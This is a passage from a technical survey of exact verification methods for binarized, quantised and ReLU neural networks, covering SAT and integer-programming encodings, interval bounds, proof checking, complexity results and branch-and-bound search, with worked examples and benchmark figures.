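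They addressed both problems during training. They set weights close to zero to exactly 0, which removes the corresponding literals from the rule. They also added a training penalty that pushes neurons towards a fixed output over the allowed inputs. Interval propagation then finds the neurons whose output is fixed, and the encoding replaces them with constants. This removes no counterexamples because the constants follow from derived bounds.

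The test network had hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons and about 623,000 weights. On MNIST, setting the small weights to 0 left only 32,000, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 96.4%. Verifying the original dense networks mostly exceeded the time or memory limits. On the thinned networks, Glucose settled at least 95% of the images within 100 seconds in all but one setting. Fixing neurons' outputs made verification another three to six times faster.

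That extra speed could make the network less robust. In one comparison on MNIST that allowed changes of up to 5 grey levels, the solver found counterexamples for 13 of 100 images before the penalty on undecided neurons and for 43 after it.

Sharing work between neurons can also shrink the formula. In the three-input example, the two neurons have the same weights on the second and third inputs, so one counter could sum those two products for both neurons. Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and called it inter-neuron factoring. Narodytska and colleagues expected little gain from it in ordinary binarized networks, where the +1 and −1 weights follow no pattern from one neuron to the next.

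### Training for small thresholds

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed both the solver and the networks. Their solver, MiniSatCS, extends the SAT solver MiniSat to handle counting rules directly, without counter circuits. For each rule, it tracks how many literals are known to be true and how many are known to be false. In the three-input example, suppose the output is false, so at most one literal can be true. If x₁ is true, the solver immediately concludes that x₂ is true and x₃ is false.

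The networks are trained with a penalty called cardinality bound decay, which applies to every threshold above 5 in proportion to the excess. Lower thresholds make counters smaller and let a solver with native rules determine a neuron's output from fewer assigned literals.

The table shows the effect on a network with four convolutional layers and three ordinary layers. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position in the image. CIFAR10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The times are averages over 40 test images, with a limit of one hour per image.

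| Data set | Penalty | Average threshold | Mean solving time | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% |
| MNIST | weakest | 4.3 | 32.8 s | 97.37% |
| MNIST | strongest | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% |
| CIFAR10 | none | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% |
| CIFAR10 | weakest | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% |
| CIFAR10 | strongest | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% |

The penalty lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points on MNIST. On CIFAR10, the weakest penalty lowers accuracy by 13 points and provides almost all the speedup, while the strongest lowers it by another six points and provides almost no further speedup. The CIFAR10 networks trained with a penalty withstood a standard attack on about 25% to 27% of test images, compared with 15% for those trained without one, which partly offsets the loss in accuracy.

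The formula remains exact and loses no solutions, because the small thresholds are part of the network. But the solver's answer applies only to the retrained network, not to the more accurate one that someone might have preferred to use.

MiniSatCS had a shorter mean solving time than every other solver in every comparison, by factors of 1.35 to about 5,105. The smallest gain was over RoundingSat, a solver that handles weighted counting rules natively, on a small CIFAR10 network. The largest was over plain MiniSat on a large MNIST network with lowered thresholds. These figures come from 40 images per case.

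Training nevertheless mattered more than the solver. On the large MNIST network trained without the penalty, MiniSatCS timed out on 65% of the images. With the penalty, even plain MiniSat took 0.24 seconds on average.

The way weights were made sparse also affected solving time. When training set small weights to 0, most of the zeros ended up in one large layer, and the convolutional layers stayed dense. Jia and Rinard instead trained a separate on-off switch for each weight, which spread the zeros evenly. On a small MNIST network with about the same share of zeros and nearly the same accuracy, the mean solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

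They also rounded the input pixels coarsely, to multiples of 0.61 for MNIST, where pixels range from 0 to 1. The largest allowed change was 0.3 in either direction, so each pixel's range was 0.6 wide and its values could round to at most two multiples, which one Boolean variable can encode. Because the rounding is part of the network, the proof also covers every unrounded image in the region.

With these measures, the system settled every image in the MNIST and CIFAR10 test sets without timing out. Jia and Rinard compared it with published results by Kai Xiao and colleagues for ReLU networks of the same shape, also trained to be easy to verify. Verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster per image for the binarized networks, including the time to write the formula.

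Verifiable accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and that the solver proves robust. On CIFAR10 with changes of up to 2/255, it was 30.5% for the large binarized network and 41.4% for the ReLU network. With changes of up to 8/255, the binarized network was slightly ahead, at 22.6% against 19.8%, partly because the ReLU verifier ran out of time on 5.4% of the images.

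An exact search also shows how much an ordinary attack misses. On the small MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.3, a gradient-based attack failed to change the label on 80.7% of the test images. The solver proved only 66.4% of the images robust. So for about 14% of the images, a counterexample existed that the attack did not find.

### Native rules with checkable proofs

MiniSatCS cannot produce a proof certificate for an UNSAT answer, because the standard proof format for SAT solvers has no steps for counting rules. CryptoMiniSat-BNN (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds native counting rules to the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat and still produces certificates. It records each clause that it derives from a counting rule. A second program converts this record into a more detailed one, and a third checks it. The checker has been formally proved correct, down to its machine code.

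Their worked example contains the three-input neuron from above, with its output fixed to false. At most one of x₁, "not x₂" and x₃ can then be true, so the solver records the clause "not x₁, or not x₃". The third program checks this step by assuming the opposite, that x₁ and x₃ are both true. The count reaches 2, which contradicts the false output, so the program accepts the clause. Of the other steps, one is of the same kind, one derives a clause from an exclusive-or constraint in the example, and the rest are ordinary reasoning with clauses.

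The test problems were 960 robustness questions from a benchmark by Teodora Baluta and colleagues. Each question asks whether flipping at most a given number of input bits can change the label. Yang and colleagues say only that the benchmark's networks vary in size, but according to Narodytska and colleagues, one network in Baluta's work had about 50,000 weights. The new solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, and the older MiniSatCS both answered all 960 questions. CryptoMiniSat-BNN took at most 75 seconds on any question, and MiniSatCS took up to 309.

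The certificates concern the 125 UNSAT questions. With a 500-second limit, CryptoMiniSat-BNN solved all 125, and its checker confirmed 124. CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver using the clause encoding, solved 77, and its checker confirmed them all. RoundingSat solved 123, but its checker finished only 67 of the proofs in time. On the questions that both pipelines completed, solving and checking together was nine times faster with native rules than with CaDiCaL.

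Checking also exposed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites the rule by flipping its literals, but the code did not update the counts to match. The solver then drew wrong conclusions, which can make a solvable formula look unsolvable. Yang and colleagues say ordinary testing would have had trouble finding the error.

The proof starts from the formula, and Yang and colleagues describe no check of the earlier step, in which a program translates the trained network into that formula. If the program rounded the threshold 3/2 down to 1 instead of up to 2, the checker would accept a valid proof about the wrong neuron. Native rules make this step easier to inspect because each neuron takes one line, whereas a clause encoding adds thousands of unchecked counter clauses per neuron.

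### Tighter integer programs

Integer programming, which performed worse than the SAT solver in 2018, has also improved. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) starts from the method's usual weakness. An integer programming solver first lets each 0-or-1 variable take fractional values, which gives a linear program that is easy to solve. For binarized networks, this relaxation is so loose that it rarely proves anything, so the solver has to split the problem into thousands of cases.

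To address this, they derive extra constraints one layer at a time. For each neuron, they compute the largest and smallest sums over everything that the previous layer might produce. If the threshold lies outside that range, the neuron's output is constant. For pairs of neurons, a small integer program tests statements such as "these two are never both 1". Both calculations use a relaxation of the previous layer (or, for the first layer, the exact input region), so the added constraints cannot rule out a counterexample.

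They also merged nine problems into one. Earlier work solved an integer program for each wrong digit, whereas in their version the solver chooses the wrong digit along with the input.

The tests used nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons and error rates between 2.3% and 7.5%. Most tests limited the total change across all pixels. With a limit of one hour per question, the single merged program settled 376 of 445 questions and typically took 212 seconds. Adding constant neurons raised this to 388 and cut the typical time to 41 seconds. With the pair constraints as well, the solver settled 431, typically in 25.5 seconds, and the typical number of cases fell from about 9,200 to 7.

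For the largest network, the biggest total change the solver could verify rose from 2.17 to 3.88 on average, still less than turning four pixels from black to white. Kim and Luedtke compared integer programs only with one another, so their results do not show whether the method now beats a SAT solver.

Kim and Luedtke also ran a smaller test that limited how much each pixel could change, using a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. The largest verified change averaged 0.032, about a tenth of the 0.3 at which Jia and Rinard settled every MNIST image in a fraction of a second. The networks are hardly comparable, because Kim and Luedtke's were ordinarily trained and used 256 grey levels per pixel. Some of the difference is probably also real fragility, since a network without robustness training may have counterexamples just beyond 0.032, where no solver could verify it.

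## Networks with few-bit integers: ranges proved before solving

Networks with one-bit numbers are too inaccurate for many tasks, so most compressed networks use a few more bits. Quantisation replaces a trained network's weights and neuron outputs with small integers, typically of 4 to 8 bits. An exact encoding of a neuron in such a network has to reproduce its accumulator, rounding and clipping, whereas a one-bit neuron reduces to counting. Interval propagation can identify, before solving, parts of the quantised arithmetic that no allowed input can reach, and the encoding can leave them out.

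### Sum, shift, clip

Each small integer stands for a fraction. With F fractional bits, the integer n stands for n/2^F, so with two fractional bits the number 1.2345 becomes 5, which stands for 1.25. The product of two such integers has 2F fractional bits, and the network must drop F of them before it passes the value on. A neuron with weights wⱼ, bias b and N-bit output therefore works in three steps:

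- the weighted sum, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b
- the shift, t = s/2^F rounded down, which drops the lowest F bits of the accumulator
- the clip, y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, t))

The clip turns negative values into 0, as ReLU does, and also caps the output at the largest N-bit number.

The neuron 5x₁ + 3x₂ from the guess-and-widen example, with inputs from 0 to 7, now has a bias of −10, a shift of two bits and a 3-bit output. The input (3, 4) gives a sum of 17, which shifts to 4, and the output is 4. The input (6, 7) gives 41, which shifts to 10, and the clip reduces it to 7. The input (1, 1) gives −2, which shifts to −1, and the clip raises it to 0.

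### The first exact encoding

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner published the first complete method for networks of this kind in 2020, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* Their encoding reproduces the network's steps in bit-vector arithmetic, with an if-then-else for the clip. The accumulator gets 2B + log₂(k) bits for B-bit numbers and k inputs, because a product needs up to 2B bits and adding k products needs about log₂(k) more. The encoding is exact, so both SAT and UNSAT answers hold for the quantised network.

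In an exact encoding, the rounding direction and the point at which the bias is added can change the output. Giacobbe and colleagues add the bias after the shift. They describe rounding towards zero, but the arithmetic shift in their formula rounds down. For a sum of −2, a two-bit shift and a bias of 3, rounding towards zero gives 0 and an output of 3, while rounding down gives −1 and an output of 2. If the bias is already in the sum, as in the example above, the difference disappears because the clip turns both 0 and −1 into 0.

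The order of the additions affects only solving speed. Hardware adds the products to the accumulator one at a time, and copying this in the formula gives a chain of 783 additions for a neuron with 784 inputs. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum in half repeatedly, which gives the same total through a tree about ten levels deep. They tested both on an MNIST network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 10 outputs, allowing changes of one or two grey levels per pixel and 16 hours per image. On the 6-bit network, Boolector, an SMT solver for bit-vector formulas, took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image with the chain and 18 minutes with the tree. From 7 bits up, Boolector always ran out of time with the chain. Z3, Yices 2 and CVC4 failed even at 6 bits.

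With the tree, the median runtime rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits, somewhat more than doubling per bit on average. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) reports that leaving out the lowest bit of every variable halves the runtime on average, but this changes the network being verified.

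### Verdicts do not carry over between precisions

Because of rounding, a proof for one version of a network may not hold for a coarser or more precise version. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. A rule that the value must be at least 0.3 therefore holds with one bit, fails with two and holds again with three.

Giacobbe and colleagues build a network with one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs that can lose or gain robustness as fractional bits are added. For the input 3/2 and changes of up to 1, the version with two fractional bits has a counterexample at 5/2, while the versions with one and three bits have none. For the input 9/2 and changes of up to 2, only the two-bit version is robust.

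They then measured how often this happens on the MNIST network. They checked the original network with Reluplex, a verifier that treats the network as if it computed with real numbers, and the quantised networks with their exact encoding. The table covers the 244 images for which every run finished.

| Bits | Robust over real numbers, not after quantisation | Robust after quantisation, not over real numbers | Counterexamples for the real-number network that fail on the quantised one |
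|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 8% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 20% |

The 0.4% at 9 and 10 bits is a single image. Much of the 25% at 6 bits probably comes from lost accuracy rather than new fragility, because the 6-bit network labels only 73.4% of these images correctly, against 94.7% for the original, and the comparison appears to count mislabelled images as not robust. At 8 bits, accuracy is 92.2%, but a proof about the real-number network would still be wrong about the 8-bit network for about one image in 35.

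The same encoding can check other properties. For a network that predicts students' maths scores, Giacobbe and colleagues put two copies into one formula, gave them inputs that differ only in gender, and raised the permitted gap between the predictions until the solver returned UNSAT. The largest possible gap was 22 points at 6 bits and 15 at 9 and 10 bits. The average test error was between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every precision, so an accuracy test would not have revealed this difference.

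### Proving the ranges

Henzinger and colleagues kept the exact arithmetic and shortened the formula in three ways. Two of them start from interval propagation. The smallest possible sum uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight, and the largest sum does the reverse. The shift and the clip never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to the two ends gives the range of the output. The clip also stops the ranges from growing without limit from layer to layer, because no output can exceed 2^N − 1.

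The table shows the example neuron when each input may move by at most 1 from a given starting point.

| Starting input | Range of the sum | After the shift | Clipping still needed | Bits for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −7 to 9 | −2 to 2 | only at 0 | 5 |
| (3, 3) | 6 to 22 | 1 to 5 | none | 6 |
| (5, 5) | 22 to 38 | 5 to 9 | only at 7 | 7 |
| (6, 6) | 30 to 46 | 7 to 11 | none, the output is always 7 | 7 |
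| any allowed input | −10 to 46 | −3 to 11 | at both ends | 7 |

**Narrower accumulators.** Without interval propagation, Henzinger and colleagues give the accumulator of a neuron with n inputs and k-bit numbers

2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits.

For k = 6 and n = 784, this is 12 + 9.6 + 1 = 22.6, so the accumulator needs 23 bits. If interval propagation proves that the sum lies between lb and ub, it needs only

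1 + log₂(max(|lb|, |ub|) + 1) bits.

A sum between −900 and 1,500, for example, fits in 12 bits. At 14 clauses per bit, the count used earlier for an adder, the 783 additions take about 252,000 clauses with 23-bit sums and 132,000 with 12-bit sums.

The formula's result must always be rounded up. For an upper bound of 64 it gives 7.02, but a signed 7-bit register holds at most 63, so 64 would wrap around to −64. Partial sums can overflow harmlessly, because dropping the higher bits after each addition leaves the same low bits as dropping them once at the end, and the final total fits.

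Clipping is an if-then-else with three possible outcomes, and the solver may have to try each. Henzinger and colleagues list when a proven range rules out some of these outcomes. If the whole range lies at or beyond one end of the clipping interval, the output is constant. If the range cannot cross an end, the comparison with that end can be dropped.

The third case in the published list must contain a misprint. It removes the clip when ub ≥ 0 and lb ≤ 2^N − 1, but every range left over from the first two cases meets this condition, so the last three cases would never apply. The example neuron's full range after the shift, −3 to 11, also meets it, and removing the clip there would give (6, 7) an output of 10 instead of 7. The condition should read lb ≥ 0 and ub ≤ 2^N − 1. Anyone who reimplements the method from the printed list would encode a different network, so neither SAT nor UNSAT results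 would be reliable.

**Shared multiplications.** One neuron's output x feeds many other neurons, and with few-bit weights the same multiplication recurs. If one connection needs 3x and another 6x, the formula can compute 3x once and shift it left by one bit to get 6x. This step doesn't use the ranges.

None of the three changes loses a counterexample. The ranges are proved to contain every value that can occur, so the simplified clip gives the same result as the full one and the narrower register can hold every total. The shared multiplication does the same arithmetic in a different order.

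### Where the speed came from

The test used a 6-bit MNIST network, and the table gives the number of images each method settled. All three columns use Boolector, which translates the problem into clauses and then calls a SAT solver, either Lingeling or CaDiCaL.

| Largest change per pixel | Images | 2020 encoding, Lingeling | 2020 encoding, CaDiCaL | All three changes, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
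| 1 grey level | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 grey levels | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 grey levels | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 grey levels | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The old encoding took a median of 8,803 seconds per settled image with Lingeling and 2,798 with CaDiCaL, while the new encoding took 5. The "three orders of magnitude" that Henzinger and colleagues report includes the effect of changing the SAT solver. With CaDiCaL for both encodings, the factor is about 560. The real gain is probably larger, because the medians leave out images on which a method ran out of time, and the old encoding settled mostly easy ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the new encoding settled 194 of 264 images, and the old one with CaDiCaL settled 52.

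Henzinger and colleagues then switched off one technique at a time on the 391 MNIST images.

| Version | Images settled | Total time on settled images |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Without shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Without minimal widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |
| Without removal of clipping cases | 88 | 83.2 hours |

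Almost all the gain comes from removing clipping cases. Using minimal accumulator widths added three images, and sharing multiplications added two. The total times don't show a clear saving either. The version without minimal widths took 2.8 hours less, but the three extra images alone could explain that difference.

This is surprising, since a narrower accumulator nearly halves the number of clauses in the example above. Henzinger and colleagues suspect the cause is how Boolector works. It first tries a fast local search, which changes values step by step to look for a solution, and translates the formula into clauses only if that fails. Narrower registers and shared products simplify the clauses but link more variables together, which may hinder the local search.

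The old encoding's results support this. With the same SAT solver and none of the techniques, it settled 115 images, compared with 107 for the version without interval analysis and 88 for the version without the removal of clipping cases. Shared multiplications and narrower registers seem to have been slightly harmful unless the clipping cases were also removed. Another reason is probably that the additions leave the solver nothing to decide once the inputs are fixed, so making them smaller only shortens each attempt, whereas removing a clipping case reduces the number of attempts.

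The published results probably come from a smaller network than the one Henzinger and colleagues describe, which has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reused the published network in *QVIP* and list it with a single hidden layer of 64. When they reran the 2021 tool on it, their count was within one image of the published one at every radius. On a network that does have both hidden layers, the same tool settled 21 of 50 images at a radius of one grey level, 3 of 49 at two and none at three or four.

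### How hard the problem is in theory

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, and they see this as part of the reason tools for these networks lag behind those for real-number networks. Others have repeated the result without its conditions. For example, Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) write in *QNNVerifier* that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case.

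The proof starts from logical formulas that contain "for all" and "there exists". A formula with k "for all" variables has 2^k cases to check. The proof builds a network whose neurons are 2^k bits wide, with one bit for each case, so a single neuron can hold a variable's value in every case. Combining these neurons bit by bit in the property checks all the cases in one step. The verification question stays short because it only has to state the width as a number.

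The construction depends on both earlier conditions, that the width is part of the problem instance and that the property can refer to individual bits. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete if either is missing. When the width is fixed, one can guess an input, run the network and check the property in polynomial time, even if the property refers to individual bits. When the property consists of linear inequalities, the problem stays NP-complete even if the width is part of the instance.

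Robustness is of this second kind because it only compares the labels' scores, so checking it for an 8-bit network is in the same complexity class as checking a ReLU network over the real numbers. The PSPACE result doesn't explain why the 6-bit networks of 2020 took so long.

Alsmann and colleagues attribute the higher complexity to the richer property language and not to quantisation. Their results suggest that the combination of the two is responsible, since the richer language makes no difference at a fixed width. Henzinger and colleagues had noted that their property language goes beyond what most specifications need. The exact complexity remains open for floating-point numbers whose exponent may have any width, where the problem is PSPACE-hard and the best known upper bound is nondeterministic exponential time. Adding two such numbers requires aligning their digits first, and the shift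 can be too long for the PSPACE method to track.

### An integer program instead of bits

Zhang and colleagues replaced bit-vectors with linear constraints. A 6-bit output can take only 64 values, so their tool QVIP gives the neuron 64 variables that are each 0 or 1, exactly one of which must be 1. If the variable for the value 3 is 1, the shifted sum must lie between 2.5 and 3.5, because their networks round to the nearest integer. QVIP uses four constraints per neuron, and the integer programming solver Gurobi looks for a solution.

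Interval propagation removes the variables for values that a neuron cannot take. In one worked example, the inputs lie between 6 and 14 and between 0 and 6, and the first hidden neuron computes (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16. This value lies between −4.1 and 7.9, so after rounding and clipping the output is between 0 and 8 and needs only 9 variables. The second neuron's output is between 9 and 27, so it needs 19. Because the bounds are proved, removing the other variables does not remove any counterexamples. Larger allowed input changes widen the ranges, so fewer variables can be removed.

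Two constants in the encoding could make the solver miss counterexamples if badly chosen. The first is a very large number M that stands in for infinity at the two ends of the clip. If a sum in an actual run could exceed M, the constraints would exclude that run, and M would act as an assumed bound. Interval propagation gives a safe value for M. The second constant is a small gap, used with "less than or equal to" to replace "less than", which Gurobi does not accept. In the example every sum is a multiple of 1/16, so a gap below 1/16 excludes nothing. With both constants chosen properly, the encoding is exact apart from rounding in Gurobi's arithmetic.

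On the 2021 network with changes of up to four grey levels, QVIP settled all 97 images within two hours each, and the bit-vector tool settled 53. On those 53, QVIP took 11 seconds in total and the bit-vector tool took 4,800, both on a single thread. On the network with two hidden layers, QVIP settled 49 of 50 images at one grey level and 10 of 49 at four, where the bit-vector tool settled none. Since both tools use interval propagation, the difference must come from the encoding and the solver. Much of the slowness of 2020 and 2021 was therefore due to the tools.

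QVIP's results also show that an extra bit doesn't always double the solving time. With changes of up to four grey levels, QVIP settled only 12 of 49 images for the 6-bit network with two hidden layers, taking 973 seconds on average. For the 8-bit network, it settled all 47 in under half a second each. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each precision, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues rounded one finished network to several precisions. Zhang and colleagues' networks with more bits were more robust, and questions are hardest when the allowed change is close to the point where the label first flips. For the same 6-bit network, QVIP settled 2 of 50 images at 6 grey levels but 35 of 47 at 30, where counterexamples are easy to find. Song and colleagues likewise found that run time increased with the number of bits only below 16 bits and only for some properties.

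### Ranges from a different arithmetic

QNNVerifier, the tool of Song and colleagues, converts a network to C and checks the resulting code. The analysis tool Frama-C first computes an interval for every neuron, and QNNVerifier writes each interval into the code as an "assume" statement. ESBMC, a program that uses SMT solvers, then searches the code for violations, ignoring every run in which a neuron falls outside its interval.

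According to the published description, Frama-C computes the intervals before the tool replaces the original operations with fixed-point ones, so an interval that holds for the original arithmetic may not hold after rounding. In the paper's example, the interval caps one neuron's value at 0.25639. With four fractional bits, the nearest possible values are 0.25 and 0.3125, and rounding in earlier steps could push the neuron to 0.3125. Because ESBMC assumes the original bound, it would discard that run and any counterexample in it. Song and colleagues write that the intervals are guaranteed to hold, but they describe no check after the conversion. Running the interval analysis on the fixed-point code would fix this problem.

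QNNVerifier also replaces curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, with tables that are accurate to 0.002. If the device uses the same table, the encoding is exact. If it computes the function differently, the tool can miss counterexamples or report spurious ones, unless the property leaves a margin for the error.

### Clipping as part of the network

In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) instead use small networks to prove that a chip design obeys a rule however long it runs. The network assigns a number to each state of the design. This number must never rise, and it must fall whenever the design passes through certain marked states. A run that broke the rule would have to visit marked states infinitely often, but the number cannot fall forever, so no such run exists. Giacobbe and colleagues train the network on random runs, then use an SMT solver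 to check whether any single step of the design violates the two conditions on the number. If the solver finds one, they train again.

The neurons use the activation function max(0, min(x, u)), with the cap u chosen before training. The cap is part of the network, so encoding it loses no counterexamples, and it limits every neuron's output from the start. The method also rounds the network to integers before the check. This rounding is harmless too, because the rounded network is itself the proof, so the result doesn't need to hold for the unrounded one. On 194 standard problems, the method completed on average 60% more tasks than the academic tool ABC and 11% more than the best commercial tool, for any time limit below five hours.

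The same cap would be unsafe if it were in the encoding but not in the network itself. The encoding would then compute the wrong output for some inputs, as it would with a register that wraps around, so neither SAT nor UNSAT results would be reliable.

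## ReLU networks over real numbers: neuron bounds and case splits

Most verifiers for ReLU networks treat every weight and value as an exact real number. The hard part is deciding whether each unstable neuron is active or inactive, since the formulas have no accumulators to narrow or clipping cases to remove. Bounds settle some of these choices in advance. They also appear as constants in the standard encoding of a ReLU, where loose bounds slow the search and a bound that is too tight excludes inputs that should be checked.

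### Encoding one neuron

Let x be a neuron's weighted sum, y = ReLU(x) its output, and l and u a lower and an upper bound on x. The neuron is unstable only if l < 0 < u. Otherwise a linear equation replaces the ReLU, either y = x (if l ≥ 0) or y = 0 (if u ≤ 0). These two cases are the neuron's phases. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2^k combinations of phases, so each neuron that tighter bounds show to be stable halves this maximum.

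For an unstable neuron, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give an encoding from Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake. It adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

This is a big-M encoding, named after the large constant M that often takes the place of u and −l.

Suppose x ranges from l = −1 to u = 3. If a = 1, the constraints force y = x and allow x from 0 to 3. If a = 0, they force y = 0 and allow x from −1 to 0. Together the two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly.

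Now suppose someone sets u to 2, although x can reach 3. For x = 2.5, a = 1 requires y to be at least 2.5 and at most 2, and a = 0 requires y to be at least 2.5 and at most 0. Neither is possible, so the formula has no solution for any input that drives x above 2. The solver therefore misses every counterexample among those inputs, even if the property concerns an output many layers later. A lower bound that is too high has the same effect. With l = −0.5, the formula excludes every x below −0.5, although the neuron outputs 0 there.

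Setting u to 10 loses nothing, because the constraint y ≤ 10a never restricts a real value of x. The cost appears when the solver relaxes the problem by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns it into a linear program. The limit u·a then rises with a while the limit x − l·(1 − a) falls, so y can be largest where the two meet:

y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against x, this line and the two lower limits enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers (2017) introduced this triangle relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) prove in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* that relaxing the big-M encoding gives exactly this triangle.

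The table shows the effect of different bounds when the true range of x is −1 to 3. At x = 1, the true output is 1.

| Bounds in the encoding | Inputs lost | Highest y that the relaxation allows at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| l = −1, u = 2 | every x above 2 | 1.33 |
| l = −1, u = 3 | none | 1.5 |
| l = −1, u = 10 | none | 1.82 |
| l = −3, u = 3 | none | 2 |

The one incorrect bound gives the tightest relaxation, so anyone who judged bounds by tightness or speed would prefer it. Relaxing the variable a does not restore the inputs that this bound excludes. With u = 2, the upper line lies below y = x for every x above 2, so no y satisfies both constraints there.

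Loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next. A later neuron that receives 1.82 instead of 1.5 has a wider range, which makes it more likely to be unstable. The area of the triangle is half of |l|·u, so with l = −1 it grows from 1.5 to 5 when u goes from 3 to 10. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls this area the relaxation error. It also describes how the fastest verifiers avoid solving a linear program for each bound. They keep the upper line but replace the two lower limits with a single line y ≥ αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Every such line lies on or below the ReLU, so the verifier can adjust α to tighten the result without losing a counterexample.

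### From Planet and Reluplex to branch and bound

General SMT solvers handle these encodings badly because they try a great many phase combinations one by one. Two specialised tools appeared in 2017. One was Planet, in which Ehlers combined a SAT solver with linear programming. The SAT solver guesses phases, and before each new guess Planet uses a linear program to check whether the triangle relaxation still has a solution with the phases chosen so far. If it doesn't, Planet looks for a small set of those phases that can't hold together and adds a clause that rules it out.

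Reluplex, by Guy Katz and colleagues, keeps a value for every variable, even while some of those values violate the ReLU equations. It first repairs the linear constraints with the simplex method for linear programs, then repairs the ReLUs one at a time, which may break linear constraints again. If it has to repair the same neuron too often, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each of the neuron's phases.

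Bunel and colleagues showed that both tools are forms of branch and bound, a general method for minimizing a function. They first add a layer to the network so that its single output is negative exactly when the property fails. Branch and bound then uses a relaxation to compute a lower bound on that output. If the bound is above 0, the property holds. Otherwise the method splits the problem in two and repeats the calculation on each part, dropping any part whose bound is above 0. It also runs actual inputs through the network and stops if one gives a negative output, because that input is a counterexample. By choosing better splits and bounds, Bunel and colleagues made verification almost 100 times faster than with the earlier tools.

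The small two-input network from the start can show one split. Its first output is y₁ = z₁ + 3z₂, with z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and both inputs between −1 and 1. The rule is that y₁ never exceeds 6.5. Both weighted sums range from −2 to 2, so the triangle relaxation gives

y₁ ≤ 4 + 2x₁ − x₂,

which reaches 7 at the input (1, −1). The real network gives 6 there, so this candidate is spurious and the question is still open.

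The verifier now splits on the first neuron. In its zero phase, z₁ is 0 and y₁ is at most 3z₂, which is at most 6. In its linear phase, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ is at most 3 + 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is also at most 6. Both parts satisfy the rule, so the verifier returns UNSAT without splitting on the second neuron. If the rule had been y₁ ≤ 5.5, the first candidate would have been a real counterexample, because the network's output reaches 6 at (1, −1).

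If the verifier has to split every unstable neuron, no relaxation remains and each part is an exact linear program. The method is therefore complete, provided that its initial neuron bounds were derived mathematically.

### Limits that only counterexamples must respect

A verifier can also use neuron bounds that some runs of the network violate, as long as no counterexample violates them. Ehlers computes such bounds by adding the negated property to the relaxation and then minimizing and maximizing each neuron's value.

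In the small network, suppose the rule is that y₁ never exceeds 5. A counterexample must satisfy 4 + 2x₁ − x₂ > 5, and since x₁ is at most 1, this makes x₁ − x₂ positive. The second neuron must therefore be in its linear phase, although it is unstable over all allowed inputs. The input (0, 1) gives x₁ − x₂ = −1, which is outside the new bound, but y₁ is only 1 there, so the rule holds. The bound is safe for this rule, but for another rule it would be an assumed bound.

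Learned clauses have the same status. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, introduce the verifier NeuralSAT, which gives each neuron's phase a true-or-false variable and searches over these variables as a SAT solver does. Their worked example has inputs x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −2 to 2 and two hidden neurons:

- p = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
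- q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is q − p − 1, and the rule is that it never exceeds 0. The search takes four steps:

1. The relaxation gives an upper limit of 1, which settles nothing.
2. NeuralSAT guesses that q is in its zero phase. The limit drops to −1, so no counterexample exists there, and the solver learns the clause "q is in its linear phase".
3. The clause implies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. With this condition the weighted sum of p is at least 0.5, so p must also be in its linear phase, without a guess.
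4. With both phases fixed, the output is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. NeuralSAT has no guess left to undo and returns UNSAT.

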